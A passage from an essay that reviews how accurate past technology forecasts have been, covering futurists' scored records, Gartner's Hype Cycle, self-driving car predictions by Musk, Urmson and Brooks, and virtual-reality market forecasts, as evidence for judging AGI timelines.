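The success rate for the same 81 predictions depends on the measure. It is 73% if a prediction has to be more than half true, 81% if half true is enough, and 89% if a prediction only has to point to a line of research that has advanced and still attracts funding. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, describe the record to NATO as "76% or better", which is true of the average and the two more generous measures.

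AGI is an information technology, so these results favour AGI forecasters somewhat. The benefit is limited, because Kahn and Wiener used trends to predict how good computers would be, while an AGI forecaster also has to know how good they must be to count as AGI. In the calculations based on time horizons, that threshold is mostly guesswork. If the definition of AGI includes a robotic test or physical work, the forecast also covers areas where forecasters have done worse.

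### Gartner's record

Gartner has published its Hype Cycle every year since the mid-1990s, with a rough number of years to productive use for each technology, so its forecasts should be easy to check. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, reviewed twenty years of the charts and reported in December 2016 that the predictions had held up "not that well." His article appeared as Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* and as Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016).

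According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), a post on a computer-networking blog, Mullany found that many technologies on the charts died, some problems took much longer to solve than anyone expected, and other technologies progressed while nobody was paying attention. He also found that major technologies could go unnoticed even as they became mainstream.

The other studies don't measure that last failure, because they score only the predictions that forecasters made. A forecaster who predicts ten minor inventions correctly but misses the internet gets a perfect score. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their own work.

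Mullany's lessons don't provide a hit rate, which would require counting how many of the technologies rated "two to five years", say, reached productive use in that time. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert tested instead whether technologies follow the curve, and reported inconsistencies in Gartner's own data. Both reviews are reasons to doubt the Hype Cycle as a timetable, but they don't show how far off a rating such as "more than ten years" for AGI is likely to be.

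### Kurzweil's marks

People cite Ray Kurzweil's record more often than any other futurist's, usually with a score of 86%. He gave himself that score, counting 115 of the 147 predictions he had made since the 1990s as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two.

Other people have given Kurzweil's predictions much lower marks. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, and they rated fewer than half of them true or mostly true. Volunteers later judged more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 plainly false. In a review of futurists' records, a former Google engineer marked a Wikipedia list of predictions that a magazine article had cited in support of the 86%, and found 7% of them right.

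The gap between 7% and 86% is too large to be explained by honest disagreement over a few borderline cases. Kurzweil's predictions often combine a technology with a claim about how common or how good it will be. A generous marker gives credit once the technology exists, while a strict one waits until ordinary people use it as described. His predictions about self-driving cars and virtual reality raise this problem. Armstrong's volunteers are probably the best guide of the three, since Kurzweil marked his own work and the engineer's score is one person's judgement, but volunteers can also be too kind or too harsh.

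The engineer's review better explains why the predictions failed. Kurzweil expects technologies to improve exponentially, and the rate of improvement itself to rise. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the gain would exceed a year per year. Anyone who lived to see that would have no fixed limit on their remaining life. But he had rounded up the rate, which was then about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and assumed it would accelerate. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long the longest-lived people can live.

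Extending a trend was the most successful method in Mullins's study, but it also led to some of Kurzweil's worst errors. NASA's forecasters and the United Nations' population experts extended carefully measured quantities over a few decades. Kurzweil applied the same curve to almost everything, including fields where the data showed slower growth or none. An AGI forecast based on a measured trend in AI systems resembles the NASA and United Nations forecasts while the trend lasts, but it resembles Kurzweil's if the forecaster extends the trend to abilities that nobody has measured.

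### Is the futurists' record "fine"?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a more favorable view of futurists in his June 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*. He had asked the consultancy Arb Research to score old predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous predictions, Arb judged a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's to be right, and about a quarter of Heinlein's.

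The former Google engineer came to the opposite conclusion. To avoid choosing people he already thought were bad, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Of those who made enough clear predictions to score, Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt wrote too vaguely for him to give them a percentage.

Much of this dispute is about how to score vague predictions. Suppose a futurist made 100 predictions, of which 30 clearly came true, 40 clearly failed and 30 could be read either way. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a score of 43%, counting them as failures gives 30%, and counting them as successes gives 60%. All three scores are defensible, and the gap between them widens when a futurist writes more vaguely.

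The engineer's own review includes nine predictions about the software industry that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. They scored 4.5 out of 9 (50%) when they were marked as written, but between 7 and 8 (more than 75%) when they were marked on whether events had moved in the direction he expected.

But leniency can't explain the whole disagreement. The engineer credited futurists with predictions that came true for reasons other than the ones they gave, and still scored nobody above 10%. He and Karnofsky also judged different people, who wrote in different decades. Asimov and Clarke may have been better forecasters than Kaku.

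Even if they had agreed on every mark, they could still have disagreed about what counts as "fine". Getting half of one's predictions right is impressive if most people at the time would have called them absurd, but poor if most people would have agreed with them. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against other people's rash claims. His record shows good judgement about which claims are rash. A sceptic could also have kept a perfect record for seventy years by betting against AGI, but a forecaster who always bets against dramatic change will miss the dramatic changes that do happen.

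The review also suggests that people who know a field in detail do better than those who apply one big idea to every field. Yegge and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s knew the software business from the inside, and they foresaw much of how the internet would change it. The evidence for this is weaker, because the engineer picked these better forecasters from memory, and people tend to remember the insiders who were right. He also names a counterexample, Steve Ballmer, who had all of Microsoft's information when he said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

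### What Tetlock found about experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these marking problems by writing the questions himself. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts to forecast elections, economic growth, defence spending and wars over periods of one to 25 years. Every question had a fixed set of answers, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. A random guess among three answers is right a third of the time, so he could compare the experts with chance.

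The experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Tetlock later wrote that there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. He also found that experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many sources and thought in probabilities. The review of futurists found something similar using very different material.

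Muehlhauser thinks people go too far when they cite this work as proof that long-range forecasting is impossible, as they often do. Accuracy fell less between short-range and long-range questions than he had expected from people's descriptions. Tetlock's 2005 results also included only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones, because the rest hadn't come due. "Long-term" in the book usually means three to five years. Tetlock's later tournaments, which identified the superforecasters, mostly used questions that resolved within six months.

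Accuracy also depends on the subject. The higher scores for computing in the studies by Albright and by Kott and Perconti suggest that some technologies are easier to forecast than politics. The price of computing fell steadily through many elections, whereas the winner of the election after next may depend on a scandal that hasn't happened yet. The arrival of AGI depends on both technology and politics. A war over Taiwan or a government ban could change the date by years, and forecasters couldn't predict either from trends in computing.

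### Why the old records settle so little

Muehlhauser looked for lessons in past long-range forecasts and concluded that there were few to find. Some forecasts were precise enough to score, such as a 1980 report's prediction that the world's population would grow by 55% between 1975 and 2000, to 6.35 billion. Many others were too vague. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be. They also expected "high-IQ machines" by 2000, and anyone scoring that prediction would have to decide whether a computer that plays excellent chess counts. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right statistics.

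He also found that forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Calibration and Brier scores can only be calculated from probabilities, and the old reports mostly use words such as "likely" instead.

This problem makes simple hit rates a poor way to judge modern AGI forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can miss most of the time. In late October 2026 the median on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, about four years away. The 30% rule would allow an error of about 14 months in either direction. But the forecasters' quartiles ran from March 2028 to October 2036, so they gave that window less than a one-in-four chance. If the system arrives in 2034, the forecast will count as a miss under the rule, although the date would be well within the range they thought likely.

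Forecasters also have little reason to be accurate if nobody will check their predictions. Muehlhauser found no sign that forecasters had ever gone back to check their own long-range studies, even the most famous ones. AGI forecasters today have somewhat more reason to be accurate, since Metaculus keeps scores and the AI Futures Project publishes reviews of its own predictions, but a futurist or a chief executive can still drop an old date without explanation.

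Muehlhauser's last objection is that when one group of forecasts does better than another, the reason could be the method, the subject, the period or the people. Only an experiment that assigned methods at random could separate the effect of the method from the others. For example, the RAND report's low score might come from asking experts for opinions, from asking those particular experts, or from the vagueness of what they wrote down.

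His doubts apply most to claims about who or what forecasts best, and less to cruder findings, such as that computing is easier to forecast than other technology. Fye and colleagues, Albright, and Kott and Perconti all found this using different forecasts and different marking rules, so it is less likely to be an accident of one set of forecasts or rules.

### Analysts against futurists

None of these studies gave analysts and futurists the same questions and compared the answers. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters have rarely competed on shared questions at all. Their separate scores are easy to set side by side, though:

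| Whose forecasts | Who marked them | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology forecasters, up to 10 years | Fye and colleagues | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% |
| Technology forecasters, 11 years or more | Fye and colleagues | The same | 14% |
| 16 institutional reports, 10 years or more | Mullins | The same | 35% |
| Kahn and Wiener | Albright's panel | Good and timely | Under 50% |
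| Five sources on military technology | Kott and Perconti's experts | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Asimov and Clarke | Arb Research | Came true, ambiguous cases left out | Just under 50% |
| Heinlein | Arb Research | The same | About 25% |
| Kurzweil | Kurzweil | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Kurzweil | A former Google engineer | Came true as written | 7% |

The table can't be used to rank analysts against futurists, because the scores were given under different marking rules and for predictions of different difficulty. Depending on which scores are compared, analysts beat futurists (76% against 7%) or futurists beat analysts (just under 50% against 14%).

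The categories of analyst and futurist also overlap. Kahn worked at a think tank and advised governments, which makes him an analyst, but *The Year 2000* is also a classic of futurism. Under Mullins's rule, he and Wiener got 37.5% right, and the RAND panel about one in six. This is a fairer comparison than any in the table, since the same team scored both under the same rule and both documents date from the 1960s. However, the forecasts were about different things, and Kahn and Wiener's score comes from only 32 forecasts.

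Kott and Perconti's list of military predictions contains the closest thing to a direct contest between an analyst and a novelist. O'Hanlon, the Brookings analyst, predicted that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms by 2020. In Peters's novel, aircraft carry both. They gave opposite answers to nearly the same question about each weapon, but two questions would prove very little. Kott and Perconti also refused to rank their forecasters, because a novelist writes to entertain and because they had removed O'Hanlon's careful discussion of uncertainty from his predictions.

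The separate rates can still help a reader decide how much to trust a stated year. The Tauri Group applied one rule to technology forecasts of ten years or more and found that between 14% and 37% were right. These forecasts came mostly from institutions with staff, data and a reputation to protect. An analyst's date for AGI in the late 2030s therefore needs a margin of many years on either side. A futurist's date needs at least as wide a margin, since no independent assessor in these studies found a futurist to be right more than about half the time.

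## Forecasts of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a closer parallel to AGI than most of the technologies in those studies. Engineers were trying to make software match a human skill, company leaders published dates for when they would succeed, and many of those dates have now passed. Most of their dates were too early. The best-known sceptic was more accurate, but some of his dates were much too late.

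### What counts as self-driving

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both, but the driver must always watch the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver takes over when alerted. A level 4 car needs no driver but works only within set limits, such as a mapped area or good weather. A level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a person could.

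No company claims to have reached level 5, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who led a research group at MIT and has founded several robot companies. He recalls that "self-driving" used to mean a family car that would take its owner anywhere without a driver. It now usually means a robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel. Brooks puts robotaxis slightly below level 4 because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck.

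In his 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks proposed a practical test for self-driving cars. An autonomous taxi must take paying members of the public where they ask to go, on ordinary streets shared with human drivers, without a human safety driver. The test is useful because it describes a service that anyone can check. It doesn't exclude remote help, which has since become the main point of dispute.

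### The forecasts and what happened

Elon Musk's promises from 2015 to 2019 appear in an article by the journalist Victor Luckerson, which Brooks quotes at length. Chris Urmson led Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, and then ran its rival Aurora.

| Group | Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Teslas have "complete autonomy" | 2017 | Missed; first driverless taxi miles about 8 years late |
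| | Musk | 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed; still not done in May 2019 |
| | Musk | 2017 | People can safely sleep in their fully autonomous Teslas | About 2019 | Missed; about 7 years late so far |
| | Musk | 2019 | A million Teslas drive so reliably that nobody needs to pay attention | 2020 | Missed; about 6 years late so far |
| | Urmson | Before 2019 | Driverless cars are so common that his son needs no licence (a hope) | 2020 | Missed |
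| | Urmson, Aurora | 2019 | Small driverless services begin | 2024 | Met |
| | Urmson | 2019 | Tens of thousands of driverless vehicles are on the road | 2024 | Missed; Waymo had about 1,800 in August 2025 |
| | Urmson | 2019 | Driverless cars phase in over 30 to 50 years | 2049–2069 | Open |
| | Waymo | February 2026 | More than 20 additional cities | End of 2026 | Open, but well behind in late October |
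| Sceptic | Brooks | 2018 | No driverless taxis in 10 major US cities before 2025 | End of 2024 | Met |
| | Brooks | 2018 | None in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | End of 2027 | Open, very likely to be met |
| | Brooks | 2018 | No driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032 | End of 2031 | Missed; about 8 years too late |
| | Brooks | 2018 | A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2031 | Open, looks unlikely |
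| | Brooks | 2019 | No driverless Tesla taxis on 31 December 2020 | 2020 | Met |

Musk repeatedly predicted that full autonomy was one or two years away. Even on the generous reading that a taxi service in a few areas counts as "complete autonomy", his 2015 forecast was eight years too early, far outside the Tauri Group's 30% rule.

Musk's 2019 forecast shows how easily a claim can grow as people repeat it. He predicted a million cars with the right hardware, reliable enough to drive without anyone paying attention. Others took him to mean a million taxis. Brooks answered that the number of truly autonomous Tesla taxis would be zero, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat the taxis if a million were running in 2020. Musk was wrong on either reading, since Tesla still calls the system in its ordinary cars "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

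Musk's record isn't unusual among executives. Brooks lists twenty predictions about self-driving cars by leaders of major companies, mostly from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he marks all eighteen as failures. He chose and judged the predictions himself, so a more lenient judge might pass one or two, especially any that promised only a limited service. Even so, all the errors he found were on the optimistic side.

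The table includes no market analysts or futurists, so it can't show whether they did better than the executives.

Waymo's promises about its own expansion have been more reliable. It said it would add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando during 2026, and had cars in all five by September. Its larger target looks out of reach, however. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company was running in six metropolitan areas in February and 15 US cities by the end of October. Opening in another city is much easier to schedule than inventing a car that needs no driver, because Waymo has done it before and knows roughly how long it takes.

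### How Brooks marks himself

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions about cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight, with dates attached. He has reviewed them every January since and has promised to continue until 2050. Few forecasters have opened their predictions to so much checking. He judges that his have held up well but were slightly too optimistic.

Much of that success comes from the form of the predictions. Most are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they fail only if it happens sooner. For example, he said that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. There is still no such lane, and the prediction would be correct even if nobody ever built one. An executive who says "by 2020" has to be right that the event will happen and about how soon, so counting correct predictions isn't a fair way to compare the two kinds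 of forecast.

Brooks has done less well when predicting that something would happen by a certain date. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031 so that driverless cars could move freely. In mid-2026 he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that this prediction was in "grave danger", because no city except perhaps Singapore had even considered such a ban.

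His clearest mistake was about self-driving taxis that pick up and drop off passengers wherever they choose. He had said no major US city would have them before 2032, even in a restricted area. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he didn't mark the prediction as a plain failure, and pointed out that humans still help the cars remotely and that Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. Around the same time he added a marking category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the predicted event but rely on hidden human help.

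The objection has some force, because in 2018 people did expect cars to drive without human help. But Brooks has since agreed to count services with remote help when he judges his prediction about 50 cities. This makes that prediction less likely to be right, so he isn't favouring himself there. If he applied the same standard to his 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it wrong.

Brooks has also underestimated Tesla recently. In January 2026 he wrote that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was years away from realistic deployment and might never arrive. Eight months later, in September, Tesla opened public rides in that car, the Cybercab, in parts of Austin, and it added Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Brooks may still be right that Tesla won't build a lasting business.

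Brooks's scorecards on AI are similarly mixed. In 2018 he predicted that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on a "next big thing" after deep learning. He counts large language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might come soon, as the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported. Investment has instead risen. Alphabet alone spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, mostly on AI computing infrastructure, up from $24 billion a year earlier.

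### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator in the United States. Tesla is growing quickly from a smaller base.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Where | 15 US cities | Eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus a supervised service around San Francisco |
| Vehicles | More than 3,600 in September | More than 1,300 in December |
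| Distance | More than 200 million autonomous miles by August | 10 million "autonomous" miles claimed in December |

Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city. The figure of 3,600 is the sum of Bloomberg's estimates for ten metropolitan areas, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces them. San Francisco has the most cars, more than 1,200, and Los Angeles has more than 900. Tesla's fleet size and both distances come from Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The list of Tesla's cities comes from a November 2026 article on the Hindi-language news site Amar Ujala. A third company, Amazon's Zoox, runs a much smaller service in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

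Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. In California, it gave a record of about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But growth there has slowed. September's weekly figure was only about 8% above April's, and third-quarter rides were 3% below second-quarter rides.

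These services are still a tiny part of American driving. The country has roughly 260 million cars, based on Brooks's calculation that 0.01% of them would be about 26,000. Waymo and Tesla together have perhaps five or six thousand, or about 0.002%. Robotaxis cover far more distance than private cars, but even if each drove ten times as far, they would account for only about 0.02% of the miles.

Waymo's safety record in California is improving. The company reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which Hubbard has comparable data. The state counts any contact, however minor, as a collision, so the rate can't be compared directly with rates for human drivers based on insurance claims or police reports.

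Tesla reports no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). That is too few miles to show much about serious crashes, which are rare for human drivers too. The figure also excludes trips with a safety monitor on board. Tesla's robotaxis mostly keep to slow streets and car parks, and the median speed before impact was 1 mph in the 43 crash reports on file with the federal regulator.

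### Rare events

Most driving is routine, and cars have handled routine driving for a long time. In 1987 the engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on an autobahn near Munich. Brooks argues that good average performance is misleading because deployment depends on how cars handle unusual cases.

An invented example shows how much rare situations matter. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation that a car can't handle, and each comes up once in a million miles on average, so the car meets one of them about every 1,000 miles. A 20-mile demonstration will go perfectly 98% of the time, but a taxi driving 200 miles a day will meet one about every five days. Even if engineers can fix each problem permanently as soon as they have seen it once, about 37% of the situations still won't have come up after a million miles of testing. Real roads are harder, since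 some situations are much rarer than others and a fix for one problem can cause another.

Some rare events also affect every car at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it's safe to go, where human drivers would decide for themselves. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stationary Waymos blocked junctions until the company suspended the service.

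Brooks saw another rare case outside his house. A delivery truck was unloading on his steep street, with a long load sticking out of the back, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks stood in front of the car to stop it. He thinks it eventually contacted a remote worker, who directed it back up the hill.

### From a demonstration to a service

A demonstration only has to succeed once, on a route its makers have chosen, while a service has to handle whatever its customers do and whatever happens on the streets, every day, with no engineer in the car. In 2019 Brooks could find no trial on public roads anywhere that had removed its safety staff. Waymo's trial in Phoenix was open to 400 approved people. Uber was aiming for its safety drivers to intervene only once every 13 miles and was falling well short of that.

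About 37 years passed between Dickmanns's announcement and the San Francisco service that Brooks accepted as resembling a normal taxi. Progress over that time was very uneven. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, reaching that total in 2020, and about a year to drive the next 10 million. By August 2026 it had driven 200 million.

Tesla moved through the last stages faster. It began carrying passengers in June 2025 in about a dozen cars, each with a supervisor, and its count of driverless miles starts in January 2026. But outsiders had difficulty telling how much of the fleet was running without supervisors. As late as 20 August, Bonk (2026) could report in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* only that the Austin fleet appeared to be doing so.

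Driverless cars still need some human help. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles. Brooks believes that robotaxis get remote help every few miles. Both could be right, because a worker can sometimes advise a car without it stopping. Either way, the remaining human work is much less than driving, but the companies' early forecasts allowed for none.

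### Regulation and cost

Regulators caused some of the delay. In late 2023 California suspended the robotaxis of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors closed the service permanently a year later. Permit requirements also influence where companies operate. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser.

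However, regulation can't explain most of the missed dates. In two cases, the limit was how well the cars drove. Texas let Tesla start in 2025, but Tesla still put a supervisor in every car. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 because of safety incidents and didn't return to them until the end of July.

Cost is another obstacle that doesn't show up in a demonstration. A robotaxi company saves the driver's wages but has to pay for remote staff, cleaning, charging and sensors. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo pays people around $20 to fix small problems that a taxi driver would handle, such as a door that a passenger left open. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second, and the cars need remote help on those miles too.

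The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in that quarter on revenue of $372 million. Hong notes that the division contains other businesses, so the loss isn't all Waymo's. Rapid expansion also costs money long before it brings in revenue. But a forecast that driverless taxis would replace private cars depended on the taxis being cheap, and nobody has yet shown that they can operate profitably on a large scale.

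Tesla is responding with a cheaper vehicle, the two-seat Cybercab, which it has invited some customers to buy for $29,990 plus $299 a month. It plans the first deliveries for December 2026. If those cars drive their owners around unsupervised, they will be the first real test of Musk's 2017 promise about sleeping in a Tesla, though at first only in Texas.

### Loose definitions

Many of these forecasts were vague enough that people could dispute whether they had come true. Kothari couldn't establish whether Tesla's claim of 10 million autonomous miles included miles with a supervisor in the car. Tesla's count of miles without a safety monitor had reached 3.11 million by mid-October. In mid-2026 Brooks complained that Tesla's "driverless" taxis all had a person inside or following in another car. Tesla could count a taxi with a car following it as unsupervised while Brooks counted it as supervised.

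Published counts of the cities Waymo serves differ. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, Herger put its total at 13 metropolitan areas, while *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported 14 cities.

These ambiguities change the delay by years. Forecasts for 2020 were about four years too early, by Brooks's account of San Francisco, if "self-driving" means a driverless taxi in part of a city. If it means a private car that can go anywhere in any weather, the forecasts are already off by six years, and nobody knows how much longer such a car will take.

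### Does a delay in cars mean a delay in AGI?

Brooks argued in 2019 that the slow progress of self-driving cars was evidence against early AGI. He reasoned that a machine with general human-level intelligence could drive at least as well as a person, so AGI couldn't come before cars that drive themselves anywhere. Urmson, who had worked on such cars for over a decade, expected them to take 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI couldn't arrive before about 2049, and would probably come much later, since driving needs only a small part of human intelligence. He forecast AGI for 2200 and later moved the date to 2300.

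The first step is sound for some definitions of AGI. The AI Impacts surveys' definition of HLMI covers every task, including driving. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes occupations that are mainly physical, so a system could qualify without being able to drive.

The figure of 30 to 50 years is much weaker support. A reader replied to Brooks with Urmson's fuller statement that small services would start within five years and then "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". This sounds like an estimate of how long driverless cars will take to spread, not of when one will first be able to drive anywhere. Brooks insisted that Urmson meant level 5. If he did not, the argument still implies that AGI must wait for level 5 cars, but it no longer gives a date for them.

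If AGI has to be able to drive, then an AGI built in 2030 would also solve driving in 2030. Someone who expects AGI that early will therefore reject a forecast of level 5 in 2049 rather than postpone AGI. Brooks's argument, like any that uses a forecast about cars in this way, can persuade only people who find the forecast for cars more convincing than the forecast for AGI. Trusting the forecast for cars more was reasonable in 2019, because engineers had far more experience of cars.

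The main reply to Brooks today is that AI systems have reached expert level in much of mathematics and programming, although no car can drive itself on every road. This undermines his assumption that AI would learn to drive long before it matched the harder parts of human intelligence. It doesn't refute his logic, since a system that can't drive still fails any test that includes driving. But skills that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse, so progress in cars is a poor measure of progress in everything else. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that coding assistants had made real progress, though he called coding a "narrow use field".

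Driving leaves less time to catch mistakes than programming or mathematics does, which helps explain the order in which AI has progressed in these fields. A programmer can run the code, find the error and try again, and a mathematician can check a proof before publishing it. A car has to make the right decision within a second or two, and a mistake can kill someone. Office work includes both kinds of task. A lawyer can have time to check a contract drafted by an AI system, but nobody has time to check the system's responses during an emergency call. For jobs like handling emergency calls, the history of self-driving cars is a good reason to expect years between an impressive demonstration and a system that can work without a person on hand.

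## Forecasts of virtual reality

Forecasts for virtual-reality headsets failed because far fewer people wanted one than analysts had assumed. The headsets have been on sale to the public since 2016, whereas driverless cars came late because engineers took longer than expected to make them good enough.

An earlier wave of virtual reality products had already failed. In the late 1980s Jaron Lanier's company VPL Research sold headsets and sensor gloves to laboratories, and in 1991 the British firm Virtuality began putting headsets in amusement arcades. Nintendo released a cheap home version, the Virtual Boy, in 1995 and dropped it within a year. The pictures were crude, and some players got headaches. When Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus for $2 billion in 2014, it was reasonable to blame the first failure on bad hardware. In Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality*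 (2016), the analyst Heather Bellini discussed how much the technology had improved since the earlier launches.

### The forecasts of 2015 to 2017

Virtual reality (VR) replaces the user's surroundings with a simulated world. Augmented reality (AR) adds images to the user's view of the real world, usually through glasses. Most of the famous forecasts added the two together, so quoting them as forecasts of VR alone makes them sound even more extravagant than they were.

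Merel (2015), in *Augmented and virtual reality to hit $150 billion, disrupting mobile by 2020*, gave the forecast of his advisory firm, Digi-Capital, that AR would bring in $120 billion and VR $30 billion. Merel admitted that there was little track record to analyse, so he reasoned from existing markets. He expected VR to appeal to console gamers and fans of 3D films, which meant tens of millions of users. People could wear AR glasses anywhere, so he compared them with smartphones and expected hundreds of millions of users paying smartphone prices. This method easily produces $120 billion, since 200 million people spending $600 each would be enough, but it assumes that people will want the glasses about as much as they want a phone.

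Digi-Capital soon lowered its total for 2020 by $30 billion, to $120 billion, because it now expected most consumer AR products a year later than before (Advanced Television, *VR revenue could be $120bn by 2020*, 2016). ABI Research (2015), another analyst firm, expected AR alone to be worth about $100 billion in 2020, with 21 million pairs of smart glasses shipped that year.

The market-research firm IDC made the highest forecast. In *Worldwide Revenues for Augmented and Virtual Reality Forecast to Reach $162 Billion* (2016), it predicted that revenue from augmented and virtual reality hardware, software and services would rise from $5.2 billion in 2016 to more than $162 billion in 2020. The release gave a growth rate of 181.3% a year from 2015, which implies a market of about $0.9 billion in 2015 and 176-fold growth over five years.

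Goldman Sachs was more careful and gave three scenarios for VR and AR combined in 2025. Hardware and software would be worth $182 billion with accelerated uptake, $80 billion in the base case and $23 billion with delayed uptake. The base case assumed 125 million headsets shipped that year, which the bank noted was far slower adoption than that of smartphones or tablets.

In October 2017, Mark Zuckerberg set a goal for VR alone, saying that Facebook wanted to get a billion people into virtual reality. Vanian (2017), in *Facebook Introduces Another Oculus Virtual Reality Headset*, and TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Has an Ambitious Goal for Virtual Reality* both noted that he gave no date, which means nobody can ever show that he missed the goal.

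### What people bought

The best figure for AR and VR spending in 2020 is IDC's own. *Worldwide Spending on Augmented and Virtual Reality Forecast to Deliver Strong Growth* (2020), published that November, put it at just over $12.0 billion. ASME's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Advancements in 2021* (2021) cites TrendForce's count of 5.5 million AR and VR devices bought in 2020.

TelecomLead's *Global AR/VR and Smart Glasses Shipments to Surge 39% in 2025* reports an IDC forecast that 14.3 million devices would ship that year, including smart glasses without displays. *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026) reports slightly higher growth than that forecast assumed, so the total was probably about 15 million. More than half were glasses without displays, such as Meta's Ray-Bans, which play audio and take photographs. That leaves fewer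 than 7.5 million devices of the kind Goldman Sachs had in mind.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Covers | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merel, Digi-Capital | $150 billion in 2020 | VR and AR | About $12 billion | 12.5 |
| ABI Research | $100 billion in 2020 | AR | Less than $12 billion | More than 8 |
| ABI Research | 21 million smart glasses in 2020 | AR | Fewer than 5.5 million | More than 3.8 |
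| IDC | $162 billion in 2020 | VR and AR | About $12 billion | 13.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, base case | 125 million headsets in 2025 | VR and AR | Fewer than 7.5 million | More than 16 |
| Zuckerberg | A billion people, no date | VR | About 20 million sales at most for the most popular headset | Not applicable |

These are among the forecasts that journalists quoted most. Modest forecasts make poor headlines, so the typical analyst may have been more accurate.

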